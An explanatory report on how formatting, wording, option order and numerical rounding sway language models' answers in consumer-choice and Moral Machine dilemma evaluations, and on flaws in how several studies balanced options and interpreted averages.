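Gemma 4 31B's log-odds of choosing the cheaper flight varied over a range of 5.19 as the number of blank lines in the prompt changed, the widest range of the four models. It seemed the steadiest because its probability of choosing that flight always stayed below 0.001. If the highest probability was exactly 0.001, the lowest was about 0.000006, and both look like zero in a table of results. Around an even split, a shift of 5.19 could move the probability from 7% to 93%.

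The model's answer to this question is stable, since it would choose the faster flight almost every time in any of these layouts. But on a question where the model is closer to undecided, a similar shift in log-odds could reverse its answer. A tester can't predict that reversal from the log-odds measured here, because the same blank lines may have a different effect on another question.

### Wording changes beside a change in price

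The size of a shift is easier to judge next to the effect of something that should matter. Mohammadi compared the effects of ten small edits, four to wording and six only to formatting, with the effect of a $150 change in the price of Flight A. He left out two other edits, including one that replaced "do you prefer" with "would you choose", because people could dispute whether they kept the meaning.

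This table shows how some of these changes affected Muse Glimmer when he made each one alone. The probabilities come from adding each shift to the original log-odds of −0.25.

| Change to the original prompt | Shift in log-odds | Probability of Flight A |
|---|---|---|
| "Flight" becomes "Option" in the list | +0.50 | 0.562 |
| "costs" becomes "is priced at" | +0.38 | 0.531 |
| both flights on one line | +0.38 | 0.531 |
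| a space after the question mark | +0.25 | 0.500 |
| "the following" becomes "these" | 0 | 0.438 |
| "Answer with a single" becomes "Reply with one" | −0.25 | 0.378 |
| Flight A costs $350 instead of $200 | −3.25 | 0.029 |

Each edit had a much smaller effect than the price. But because the original choice was a near-tie, three of the ten edits reversed it, and another three produced an exact tie.

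The separate shifts in the log-odds from the ten edits sum to 2.0, but making all ten together raised the log-odds by only 0.5. Putting both flights on one line raised the log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit, but lowered them by 0.38 when it was made last, after the other nine. The edits also changed the effect of the price, from −3.25 in the original prompt to −2.50 after all ten.

Mohammadi handles these interactions with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The eleven changes can be made one at a time in any order, and a change's Shapley value is the shift in log-odds when it is added, averaged over every possible order. The eleven values sum to the combined effect. To calculate them, he scored all 2,048 combinations of the changes.

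For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more on three quarters of them. Questions about hotels and smartphones gave similar results. This comparison favours the edits because it adds up the sizes of their ten credits, even when they partly cancel out. For Muse Glimmer on the near-tied flight question, these sizes add up to about 1.2, but the net effect of the edits was 0.5. The results still show that a researcher who can choose among many wordings can shift some answers about as much as a price change would.

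The $150 price change also gives a scale for comparing models. The median credit for this change was 9.4 in Gemma 4 31B and 1.5 in Muse Glimmer. Gemma's range of 5.19 under blank lines was therefore about half the typical effect of the price change on that model. In Muse Glimmer, the same range would have been more than three times the price effect.

Wording can also affect an estimate based on many choices. Mohammadi used each model's answers to all sixteen flight questions to estimate how many dollars the model would pay to save an hour of travel. Across the 1,024 combinations of the ten edits, the estimate ranged from about $47 to $86 for Muse Glimmer and from $44 to $57 for Gemma 4 31B. These figures are rough because the questions used only two prices and two travel times.

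### Adding "only" before the price

Sellers write "only $200" to make a price seem low. In the original flight question, adding "only" before the $200 raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, the same increase the four invisible characters had produced. Someone who tested just that prompt could easily conclude that the model responds to this sales technique as a human customer might.

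Mohammadi then added "only" to each of the 1,024 versions of the question that the ten edits can produce. Adding the word raised the probability of the cheaper flight in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. The average effect on the log-odds was −0.01. When the question used "is priced at" instead of "costs" and had no other edit, adding "only" had no effect.

The other results suggest the effect was least consistent where the model had to trade money against time. Muse Glimmer's results were also mixed on the mirror-image question, which listed the fast flight first. In the six questions where the prices differed and one flight was clearly better, "only" lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in most versions, ranging from 612 to 946 of 1,024 depending on the question. Both Gemma models were consistent even on the original trade-off. The word lowered the cheaper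 flight's probability in 1,021 versions for the larger model and 994 for the smaller, the opposite of what a seller would want. An effect that persists across hundreds of rewordings is more likely to be a response to the word itself, whereas Muse Glimmer's answer to the original question depended on the surrounding words.

Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" before the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, a slightly larger drop than the five blank lines caused. This sentence is harder to call irrelevant than blank lines because it identifies the chooser as a consumer, but it gives no information about that person's budget or tastes.

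### How much of the answer comes from the prices?

Mohammadi also used Shapley values to divide the credit for an answer among the words of the prompt, replacing missing words with underscores. For Muse Glimmer's answer to the original question, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit. The instruction to answer with a letter received more, and the "B" at the end of that instruction was the most influential single piece of the prompt.

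This understates how much the flights' prices and travel times affected the model's choice. The prompt has 49 pieces, so an equal division would give the four values 8.2%. The Shapley value also averages over many prompts that consist mostly of underscores, where a price on its own means little. In the complete prompt, removing any one price or travel time shifted the log-odds by 1.5 to 2.3, several times the largest shift from a single edit. The share also depends on how the analyst divides the text. For Qwen, the median rose from 19% to 65% when Mohammadi treated all the other words as one piece.

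The models could read the numbers. In ten of the sixteen flight questions, one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other measure, and every model gave that flight a probability above 0.9. The instruction may get so much credit simply because a model can't give a sensible one-letter answer without it.

The study did not include human respondents, so it can't show how closely the models' choices match those of real customers, or whether the visible changes would affect people too. It also tested only four open-weight models, which answered short questions about consumer products without extended reasoning. The shifts may differ in size for larger commercial models, or for surface edits to questions about a moral dispute.

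### Why the log-odds move in steps

The log-odds in the first table are all multiples of 0.125, probably because of how the computer stores numbers. Mohammadi states that the models' weights were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, and 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16. The steps in Muse Glimmer's results therefore suggest that its logits for "A" and "B" were between 16 and 32 on this question, though he reports only the differences between logits. He found finer steps over a much larger set of flight prompts, many with words missing, from 1/16 for Muse Glimmer and Qwen to 1/128 for Gemma 4 31B.

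Rounding can enlarge a preference or remove it. Suppose a model's exact logits for two options are 20.07 and 20.06. Rounded to the nearest 0.125, they become 20.125 and 20, so the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.125 and the first option's probability rises from 50.2% to 53.1%. If the exact logits are 20.18 and 20.07, both become 20.125 and the options tie. Rounding may therefore have hidden a small shift in some of the 248 versions where "only" had no measured effect.

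Rounding the final logits probably doesn't explain the effect of the four invisible characters. With steps of 0.125, each logit can be off by up to 0.0625, so the gap between two logits can be off by up to 0.125. Comparing two prompts involves two such gaps, so the error can reach 0.25, which is less than the observed shift of 0.375. The move from 0.531 to 0.500 after a fifth character corresponds to only one step in the logit gap, so rounding alone could have caused it. Rounding inside the network may add to either shift.

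### The same prompt on different hardware

Numerical errors can also reverse a near-tie when the text of the prompt stays exactly the same, because the result of a long sum depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a version of the paper on numerical nondeterminism mentioned earlier, gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same result in both orders.

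A language model performs a huge number of such sums for every token, and the software splits them among the processor's cores. How it splits them depends on the hardware and on the batch, the group of requests that the processor handles together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient. The order in which the software adds the numbers determines whether "eggs" or "butter" gets the highest score.

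According to an explanation by Thinking Machines that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the answers of commercial services usually vary because the number of other requests the service is handling changes, which changes the size of the batch. A user who sends the same prompt twice has no control over this. Thinking Machines argues that the unpredictable order in which the cores finish, which many people assume is the cause, usually isn't, because a typical run of a model contains no additions that depend on which core finishes first. The problem also affects services that run on other types of processor.

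Yuan and colleagues give an example of two runs of the same prompt that diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a gap of 0.125 in log-odds. In the other, the two words were almost exactly tied, with "have" ahead. A gap of 0.125 is again the spacing between adjacent bfloat16 values for logits between 16 and 32.

The main experiment covered four models at temperature zero, with two types of processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. On a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve setups. With FP32, the variation disappeared. A similar-sized model that did not write long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. Long reasoning gives more room for variation than an immediate one-letter answer, because a near-tie can go the other way at every token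 and one changed word can alter the rest of the reasoning.

Near-ties account for most of these changes. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in bfloat16 and in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. For a small model, TinyLlama, the outputs differed on 59 of 100 maths problems. In 30 of those, the two leading tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16 at the point measured. The median gap between the leading tokens was about 0.00001 where the outputs differed and 5.9 where they agreed. Similar rounding errors had built up inside the network in both groups, so whether they changed the output depended on the size of the gap.

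The numerical errors in that study were small, typically about 0.03 per logit. Muse Glimmer's shift after four invisible characters was more than ten times as large, although the comparison is loose because the models differ. In other settings, numerical errors can be about as large as the effect of an edit. Qwen's log-odds moved by up to 0.25 when Mohammadi changed the other prompts in its batch. Another check gave a difference of 0.31, so in his tests of "only" he counted any shift in Qwen of 0.31 or less as zero.

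Testers can reduce numerical variation by calculating in FP32, but this takes more time and memory. Du and colleagues recalculated only the final logits in FP32, and only when the top two were less than 0.001 apart. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and slowed the model by less than 4%. The benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more. Testers can also use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that such systems produce identical outputs on repeated runs.

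These methods resolve a near-tie the same way every time, but the answer can still depend on an irrelevant detail of the prompt. Mohammadi had already set up Muse Glimmer so that other prompts in the batch could not affect its scores, and his checks found no variation between batches. Four invisible characters in the prompt still reversed the model's choice of flight.

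## The Moral Machine test and its unbalanced options

A form effect can distort results more when a tester averages thousands of answers. If the options are unevenly arranged, the average can show a moral preference that the model doesn't have. This happened in an influential test of language models' moral choices. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) adapted the test from the Moral Machine, a website where people decided what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail.

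Takemoto turned the website's scenarios into text. In his example, a car carrying a man, a woman and a boy approaches two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal. In Case 1, the car continues ahead and kills the pedestrians. In Case 2, it swerves into a concrete barrier and kills the passengers instead. The model has to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2".

The scenarios cover nine moral dimensions. Each scenario contrasts one of six pairs: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, higher or lower social status, fit or less fit, and female or male. It may also include up to three further contrasts: whether the car swerves or stays on course, whether it spares pedestrians or passengers, and whether the pedestrians are obeying the law.

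Several things can differ at once, so a single answer doesn't show which of them mattered. Takemoto used the original study's measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the chance of being spared when one attribute changes. For age, it is the share of young-versus-old scenarios in which the model spares the young, minus the share in which it spares the old. If those shares are 70% and 30%, the AMCE is +0.4. It is +1 if the model always spares the young and 0 if age makes no difference. The other attributes vary randomly, so their effects should average out. The effect of an option's position averages out only if the option that spares the young appears as Case 1 as often as it appears as Case 2.

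Takemoto gave 50,000 scenarios to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B, and 10,000 to GPT-4. He excluded replies that didn't clearly pick a case, about 5% for the two GPT models and 20% for Llama 2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred humans to pets and larger groups to smaller ones, as people had on the website. PaLM 2 leaned slightly towards saving fewer people, and Llama 2 towards saving men and lawbreakers. Takemoto concluded that the models' priorities broadly matched human ones, most closely for the GPT models, but might be more uncompromising. He thought the match suggested that the models might be suitable for self-driving cars.

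PaLM 2's choice to spare the smaller group already looked suspicious, because when Takemoto asked for a reason, the model often answered, falsely, that this would result in fewer deaths.

### How always answering "Case 1" looks like a moral preference

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the test on Llama 2 7B and got nearly identical results. They then kept the scenarios and changed the prompt. When they swapped the labels, so that "Case 2" came first, the model strongly preferred "Case 1" whatever it contained. Swapping the contents under the original labels also changed its apparent preferences substantially. When they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all its apparent preferences reversed.

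This last result puzzled Oh and Demberg because a model that always picks the second option ignores who is in it, so every AMCE should be close to zero. They checked Takemoto's scenario generator and found that it distributed the attributes unevenly. In 8,342 scenarios that contrasted a larger group with a smaller one, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times.

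A model that always answers "Case 1" saves the larger group in 6,256 of the 8,342 scenarios, or 75%, and the smaller group in 25%. Its AMCE is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50, which looks like a strong preference for saving more people. The table applies the same calculation to Oh and Demberg's counts for all six main dimensions, before and after they corrected the generator.

| A positive AMCE favours | Always "Case 1", original scenarios | Always "Case 1", balanced scenarios |
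|---|---|---|
| larger groups | +0.50 | −0.02 |
| humans over pets | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| the young | −0.51 | 0.00 |
| people of higher status | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| the fit | +0.49 | −0.02 |
| women | −0.49 | −0.01 |

A model that always answers "Case 2" gets the same values with the signs reversed. On the original scenarios, it would appear to favour smaller groups, humans, the young, people of lower status, the less fit and women.

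Two of the other dimensions were completely unbalanced. Passengers and pedestrians each kept the same case number in all 24,831 scenarios that compared them, as did swerving and staying on course in all 24,805 of theirs. No analysis of those answers can separate a preference for pedestrians, for example, from a preference for their case number. Only the law dimension was balanced.

The signs in the table allow a rough check of the 2023 results. Llama 2's preferences for larger groups, people of higher status, the fit and men match a lean towards Case 1. PaLM 2's preferences for smaller groups, humans, people of lower status, the less fit and women match a lean towards Case 2. Takemoto found these two models the least like people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fit neither pattern, because they favoured both larger groups and humans, and the imbalance pushes these preferences in opposite directions. At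 least some of their preferences must therefore have come from the content.

A general lean towards Case 1 doesn't fully explain even Llama 2's results. In Oh and Demberg's repetition of the test, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in only 53% of its valid answers. If that lean was the same in every scenario, the imbalance would produce an AMCE of about 0.5 × (0.53 − 0.47) = 0.03. A larger follow-up by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, reports that Llama 2 preferred men by more than 0.1. Either the model had some real preferences, or it leaned strongly towards Case 1 in some kinds of scenario and Case 2 in others, and these leans nearly cancelled out.

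### The same test with balanced options

Oh and Demberg corrected the generator and tested eight models on the new scenarios. OLMo-SFT, a small open model, chose Case 2 in 49,521 of 50,000 trials (99.04%), and another version, OLMo-DPO, chose it in 95.79%. Because the options were now balanced, many of the two models' AMCEs were close to zero. OLMo-SFT's answers followed a fixed pattern, although Oh and Demberg describe the models as choosing at random with respect to these dimensions.

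The exception was a marked preference for passengers over pedestrians. Oh and Demberg point out that OLMo-SFT chose Case 1 in only 237 of the scenarios contrasting the two, and spared the passengers in all 237. But there were about 25,000 such scenarios, so those answers could shift the AMCE by only about 0.02. The marked preference must come from something else, possibly the scenarios or the analysis.

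The larger models favoured one slot less strongly and showed preferences on several dimensions, though these often differed from the ones Takemoto had reported. Llama 3.1 70B chose Case 1 in 46% of trials and Case 2 in 53%. GPT-4 chose Case 1 in 33% and Case 2 in 59%, and its other answers were invalid. On the original scenarios, that lean towards Case 2 would by itself give GPT-4 an AMCE of about −0.14 for fitness, which would look like a preference for sparing less fit people. The value bin Ahmad and Takemoto report is −0.1, so this apparent preference may be an artefact. On balanced data, Oh and Demberg found it hard to identify any preference about fitness.

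### Sixteen versions of each dilemma

Balancing removes false preferences from the average, but individual answers can still depend on the form of the prompt. Oh and Demberg gave four open models each balanced scenario in 16 versions, using eight prompts, each with two sets of labels. They swapped labels or contents, changed the separators between parts of the prompt, turned the instruction into a question, or asked which case was better "for you". One prompt told the model never to start its reply with "I", to prevent refusals such as "I cannot choose".

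The table shows how often the chosen content differed from the choice under the original prompt, and how often it was the same in all 16 versions.

| Model | Labels swapped | Contents swapped | "(A)/(B)" labels | Same in all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.0% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0% | 78.2% | 38.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.7% | 19.3% | 19.8% | 12.61% |

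Oh and Demberg discarded invalid answers, so the flip rates for Llama 2, which often refused to choose, cover only the dilemmas it answered. Its flip rate reached 97% when the prompt used "(A)/(B)" labels and forbade replies starting with "I". Its valid answers were most often "Case 1" with the original prompt and always "(B)" with the changed one.

Oh and Demberg interpret Mistral's results as a preference for a label, but a preference for a position fits better. A model that followed a label would change its choice when the labels were swapped, and Mistral kept its choice in 90% of those cases. A preference for a position would match what Wei and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B on two-option questions.

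Two features of the test make the models look less consistent. First, the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6 and did not report how often repeating the same prompt changed the answer, so some of the changes may be sampling noise. Second, a single unusual version is enough to keep a scenario out of the last column. For example, printing "(B)" before "(A)" changed 52% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, while keeping the original labels and changing only the separators affected about 11%.

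The flip rates for separate dimensions are more informative. Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 scenarios for each of the six main dimensions in which nothing else differed. Here they compared three answers, one to the original prompt and one to the altered prompt under each set of labels, and counted a flip if any of them disagreed. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce a flip rate of 75%. When the contents were swapped, Llama 3.1 70B's rates were:

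- 4% for humans or pets;
- 16% for more or fewer characters;
- 39% for higher or lower status;
- 73% for young or old;
- 78% for fit or less fit;
- 76% for female or male.

The model fairly consistently chose to spare humans over pets, but its choices based on age, fitness and gender were about as inconsistent as random ones.

### Do unstable answers show a lack of moral reasoning?

Oh and Demberg concluded that the models cannot reason morally in dilemmas. To check whether the models had misunderstood the task, they added a control with an obvious right answer, a choice between killing a group of pedestrians and sparing the same people.

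| Model | Average accuracy, "Case 1/2" | Average accuracy, "(A)/(B)" | Correct in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 89.5% | 51.3% | 4.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.4% | 81.5% | 27.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 90.9% | 22.85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.4% | 94.1% | 64.52% |

All four models could usually do the task when the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". With "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 did little better than chance because it still tended to answer "(B)". Oh and Demberg accept that Llama 2 did poorly on the dilemmas partly because it failed to follow the instructions. For the larger models, they argue that the problem must lie in how the models represent moral values or combine them.

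The control shows only that an option's content can outweigh its position when one option is clearly better. On a dilemma, the model may be unable to weigh the considerations, or it may find them nearly equal. In both cases the logit gap is small and the form of the options can decide the answer. The control is also a poor test of moral reasoning, because a model could pass it just by avoiding the option that mentions death.

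Llama 3.1 70B's answers on gender were unstable even when gender was the only difference, which suggests that combining values isn't the main difficulty, at least for this model. A preference based on gender would also be hard to defend. Takemoto notes that preferring to spare women conflicts with norms of equal treatment, including the German ethics commission's guidelines for automated driving. If a model gives a man's life and a woman's life equal weight, the gap is zero, but the test doesn't allow a tie, so something irrelevant has to decide the answer.

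This defence doesn't fully explain the results for scenarios that differed only in the number of characters. Llama 3.1 70B's flip rate on these was 73% when the labels were swapped, and most people wouldn't call the choice between more deaths and fewer a tie. The odd layout is part of the explanation, because printing "(B)" before "(A)" also lowered the model's accuracy on the obvious question from 98% to 79%. Its 12.61% consistency on dilemmas is therefore most fairly compared with its 64.52% consistency on obvious questions. The difference is still large, but we would expect it if the model only weakly preferred one option in many of the dilemmas.

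Oh and Demberg sampled the models' answers and didn't measure the gaps, which Kwon and colleagues could read from the probabilities in their later 32-model study. Oh and Demberg also assume that such small changes wouldn't substantially affect people's moral judgments. But *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that order and wording affect human moral judgments too, and describes it as unsettled whether the effects are larger in language models. Oh and Demberg's results show that the earlier conclusions about what these models value were unreliable, but not that the models can't reason about moral questions.

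### Did the 52-model follow-up balance its options?

bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the test to 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. Their paper is dated 31 December 2024, so it came before Oh and Demberg's critique was published. They generated the scenarios with their previous method, used the same prompts and included the 2023 results. They mention neither balancing the options nor asking in both orders, so the imbalance probably carried over.

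Some of the findings are too large for the imbalance to explain fully. For GPT-4, the AMCEs for saving humans and for saving larger groups were both above 0.9. The imbalance can account for only about 0.5 on either dimension, and it raises one AMCE while lowering the other.

The paper's main conclusion, that larger open models tend to be closer to human preferences, is less secure. The rank correlation between size and distance from the human results was −0.54, but several of the small models show signs of following a slot. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B appeared to prefer pets to humans and men to women, as a model that leans towards Case 1 would. Gemma 2 2B and 9B appeared to prefer smaller groups (−0.4) and humans (+0.6), as a model that leans towards Case 2 would, although +0.6 is slightly more than the slot alone could produce. If small models follow the slot more often, their results will be further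 from the human results for that reason alone, and the correlation could partly measure how easily the form of a question affects a model.

The results on passengers and pedestrians are the hardest to interpret, because each group always appeared in the same slot. After an update, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from an AMCE of −0.7, favouring passengers, to +0.7, favouring pedestrians. Its moral preferences could have changed, or it could have switched from favouring one slot to favouring the other. A switch that large would probably have disturbed its other preferences too, but the Gemini models favoured humans and larger groups throughout. Only scenarios that put each group in both slots could distinguish the two explanations.

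### Can a fixed correction replace balancing?

Ng and Kasneci (2026) took a different approach in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*. They asked four language models whom a robot should help first. In one dilemma, the robot could offer therapy to either three dementia patients or one. In another, it could offer a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient. They used nine scenarios in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, each with four prompt styles. They then compared the answers with the original Moral Machine data, about 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people, to see whether the models' preferences varied between countries as people's do.

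Option A was always the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status. The share of "A" answers therefore combines the preference for those people with any pull towards the first option or the letter A. To check whether this mattered, Ng and Kasneci repeated the analysis after subtracting 5 percentage points from every share of "A" answers, and again after subtracting 10. Their main measure compares the order of countries by the models' preferences with their order in the human data. It hardly changed, going from 0.086 to 0.087 with 5 points subtracted and 0.082 with 10.

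This stability was guaranteed, because subtracting the same number from every country's share can't reverse their order and can only create ties when shares reach zero. Another of their checks has the same problem. They found 163 results with no sign that the model adjusted to the country, and in 143 of these it chose "A" all 100 times. Because these results hardly changed after the subtraction, Ng and Kasneci concluded that position had not caused them. But a model that always answers "A" would give 100% in all four languages, and 95% or 90% in all four after the subtraction.

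Correcting by a fixed number of points is also wrong. This table uses the simple model from the start of the report, with a temperature of 1 and a pull of 1.5 towards Option A.

| Preference for A's content, in logits | "A" without the pull | "A" with the pull | Points to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 18% | 13 |
| −1 | 27% | 62% | 35 |
| 0 | 50% | 82% | 32 |
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 19 |
| 3 | 95% | 99% | 4 |

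The pull toward "A" is the same in every row, but the right correction ranges from 4 to 35 points. In the second row, the model prefers the content of Option B but chooses "A" 62% of the time. Subtracting 10 points leaves 52%, so the result still identifies the wrong group as the preferred one.

Some models lean the other way. GPT-4 favoured Case 2 on the balanced driving dilemmas, so subtracting points from the first option would make its results less accurate. As Didenko and colleagues explain, always putting the target option in the same position shifts the results by an amount that differs from model to model. Even a separate correction for each model may not be enough, because the position effect can also vary with the question, as in *JEV versus LLMs*, and with the language, as Li and colleagues found for GPT-5.2. A difference between languages could change the ranking of the countries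 even if the model's moral preferences stayed the same.

Ng and Kasneci do have evidence that the models weren't simply choosing "A". In 302 of the 576 combinations of model, scenario, language and prompt style, all 100 answers were the same, and in 64 of these the answer was "B". GPT-4o, for instance, often favoured the person of lower status in care settings and the person of higher status in public services, so it must have been responding to the content in at least some of these dilemmas. But this evidence can't show why the model always chose "A" in any particular one of the other 238 combinations.

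Ng and Kasneci sampled every prompt 100 times with the options in the same order. They leave full counterbalancing to future work, but they could have done it with the same number of answers by taking 50 samples in each order.

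## What an average near 50 percent can mean

Suppose a tester balances the driving dilemmas, gives a model 1,000 that contrast young people with old, and finds that it spares the young in half of them. The Moral Machine's effect measure is then zero, and the obvious conclusion is that age makes no difference to the model. But three very different models would produce this result:

- An undecided model gives both options a probability of 50% in every dilemma.
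- A slot-following model gives Case 1 a probability of 98%, whatever it contains. The young are in Case 1 half the time, so it spares them half the time.
- A divided model chooses firmly, but not always the same way. It spares the young with a probability of 98% in half of the dilemmas and 2% in the rest.

The difference matters to anyone who relies on the answers. The undecided model answers at random, and the slot-following model's answers are largely arbitrary. But something in the dilemmas determines the divided model's choices, and a tester would want to know what it is.

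Kwon and colleagues collected data that could distinguish such models. They had 32 open models answer 9,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma isolated one of nine moral dimensions, with 1,000 dilemmas per dimension.

### Confidence and entropy

Their measure of confidence is (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the likelier option. It is 0 when p is 50%, 0.25 at 75% and 0.92 at 98%. A logit gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.21, and a gap of 3 gives 0.82. The undecided model has a confidence of 0, and the other two have 0.92. Confidence can't separate slot-following from divided choices because it ignores which option is likelier.

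Kwon and colleagues also use binary entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy H of a choice between two options is 1 bit when one option has a probability p of 50%, and 0.14 bits when p is 98%. Near an even split, entropy and confidence, (2p − 1)², carry the same information, because H is roughly 1 minus 0.72 times the confidence. At 75%, this approximation gives 0.82 bits instead of the exact 0.81. It is too inaccurate for firm choices, since at 98% it gives 0.34 bits instead of 0.14.

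For a whole set of dilemmas, there are two ways to combine averaging with entropy:

- Total entropy is the entropy of the average probability. It measures how hard it is to predict an answer without seeing the dilemma.
- Conditional entropy is the average of the entropies of the separate dilemmas. It measures the uncertainty that remains once we know which dilemma the model faces.

Total entropy minus conditional entropy is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the dilemma helps to predict the answer. Mutual information can't be negative because the entropy curve is arched, so the entropy of the average of two probabilities is never less than the average of their entropies.

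For the divided model, the average probability of sparing the young is (0.98 + 0.02)/2 = 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each dilemma has an entropy of 0.14 bits, so the conditional entropy is also 0.14 bits and the mutual information is 0.86 bits. For the undecided model, the total and conditional entropy are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

### Coding answers by content or by slot

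Before calculating any of this, a researcher has to decide whether p is the probability of sparing the young (coding by content) or of choosing Case 1 (coding by slot). The table gives results for both. It assumes that the young appear in Case 1 in half of the dilemmas, including half of each kind that the divided model treats differently. The last row adds a model that spares the young 98% of the time.

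| Model | By content: total, conditional, mutual | By slot: total, conditional, mutual |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Slot-following | 1, 0.14, 0.86 | 0.14, 0.14, 0 |
| Divided | 1, 0.14, 0.86 | 1, 0.14, 0.86 |
| Always favours the young | 0.14, 0.14, 0 | 1, 0.14, 0.86 |

Coding answers by content makes the slot-following model look exactly like the divided one. Its probability of sparing the young is 98% when they are in Case 1 and 2% when they are in Case 2, and the calculation does not include the reason for the change. Coding by slot distinguishes these two models but makes the divided model look like one that always favours the young, so a researcher needs both codings to tell the three models apart. The conditional entropy is the same under either coding because H(p) and H(1 − p) are equal.

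Kwon and colleagues don't state which coding they use. Their probability formula refers to the slots "1" and "2", but they describe the resulting distributions as showing how models weigh options such as favouring younger people, which suggests coding by content. At one point they also define p as the probability of the preferred choice. If that p were used in the entropy formulas, every firm model in the table would have a mutual information of zero.

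They interpret mutual information as how much the scenario reduces uncertainty about the decision. When decisions are coded by content, the order of the two cases counts as part of the scenario, so a model that always chooses the option in the same position gets a high value.

### Swapping the two cases

Asking each dilemma with the options in both orders tells the models apart without an entropy calculation. This table gives the probability of sparing the young in one dilemma.

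| Model | Young in Case 1 | Young in Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 50% |
| Slot-following | 98% | 2% |
| Divided, half of the dilemmas | 98% | 98% |
| Divided, the other half | 2% | 2% |

The two probabilities add up to 1 in both the undecided and the slot-following model, but to 1.96 or 0.04 in the divided model, so the content must have affected the divided model's choice. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applies the same logic to legal questions with four options. It shows models the options without the question and puts the correct option in each slot in turn. If a model ignored the options' content, its four accuracies would be the rates at which it picked each slot, and they would add up to 1. GPT-5.6 scored close to 0.50 in every slot, a total of about 2, so it must have been using the content.

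The swap has to change only the order of the cases. A model that always chooses to keep the car on course, whoever is in its path, would be consistent, but its choices would be split between the age groups for a reason unrelated to age. It would choose the same outcome in both orders. The tester would then need to exchange the groups between the lanes to find out what determines its choices.

Real models usually fall between these types. In one example from *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B chose product descriptions it had written over others in 63% of trials. But for 72% of the pairs, its choice depended on the order. In the remaining pairs, where it made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own text 83% of the time. Choosing by position had pulled the average towards 50% despite this strong preference.

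An average can also stay steady while individual answers change. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test on social-bias questions whose answer options were two groups and "unknown". The researchers asked every question three times, rotating the positions of the options. Using only one rotation would have changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and naming a group when only the positions changed.

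### Confidence depends more on the model than on the question

Kwon and colleagues found that confidence varied more between models on the same moral dimension than between dimensions for the same model. Across all dimensions, most Gemma models were confident and most Llama models were relatively unsure. A few models, such as the small Qwen3 0.6B, varied a lot from one dimension to another. In the original Moral Machine data, by contrast, people strongly preferred saving more lives but were divided on whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the language models were about equally confident on both.

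Kwon and colleagues conclude that a model's architecture and training affect its confidence more than the subject of the dilemma does. This could happen in at least two ways. Some kinds of training may widen all of a model's logit gaps, much as a lower temperature would. Or the confidence may come largely from a preference for one slot, which would be similar whatever the dilemma was about. The reported confidence values can't distinguish these explanations.

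An older study of survey questions found a similar pattern and traced it to the form of the options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and many were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. As in the moral tests, the researchers measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter.

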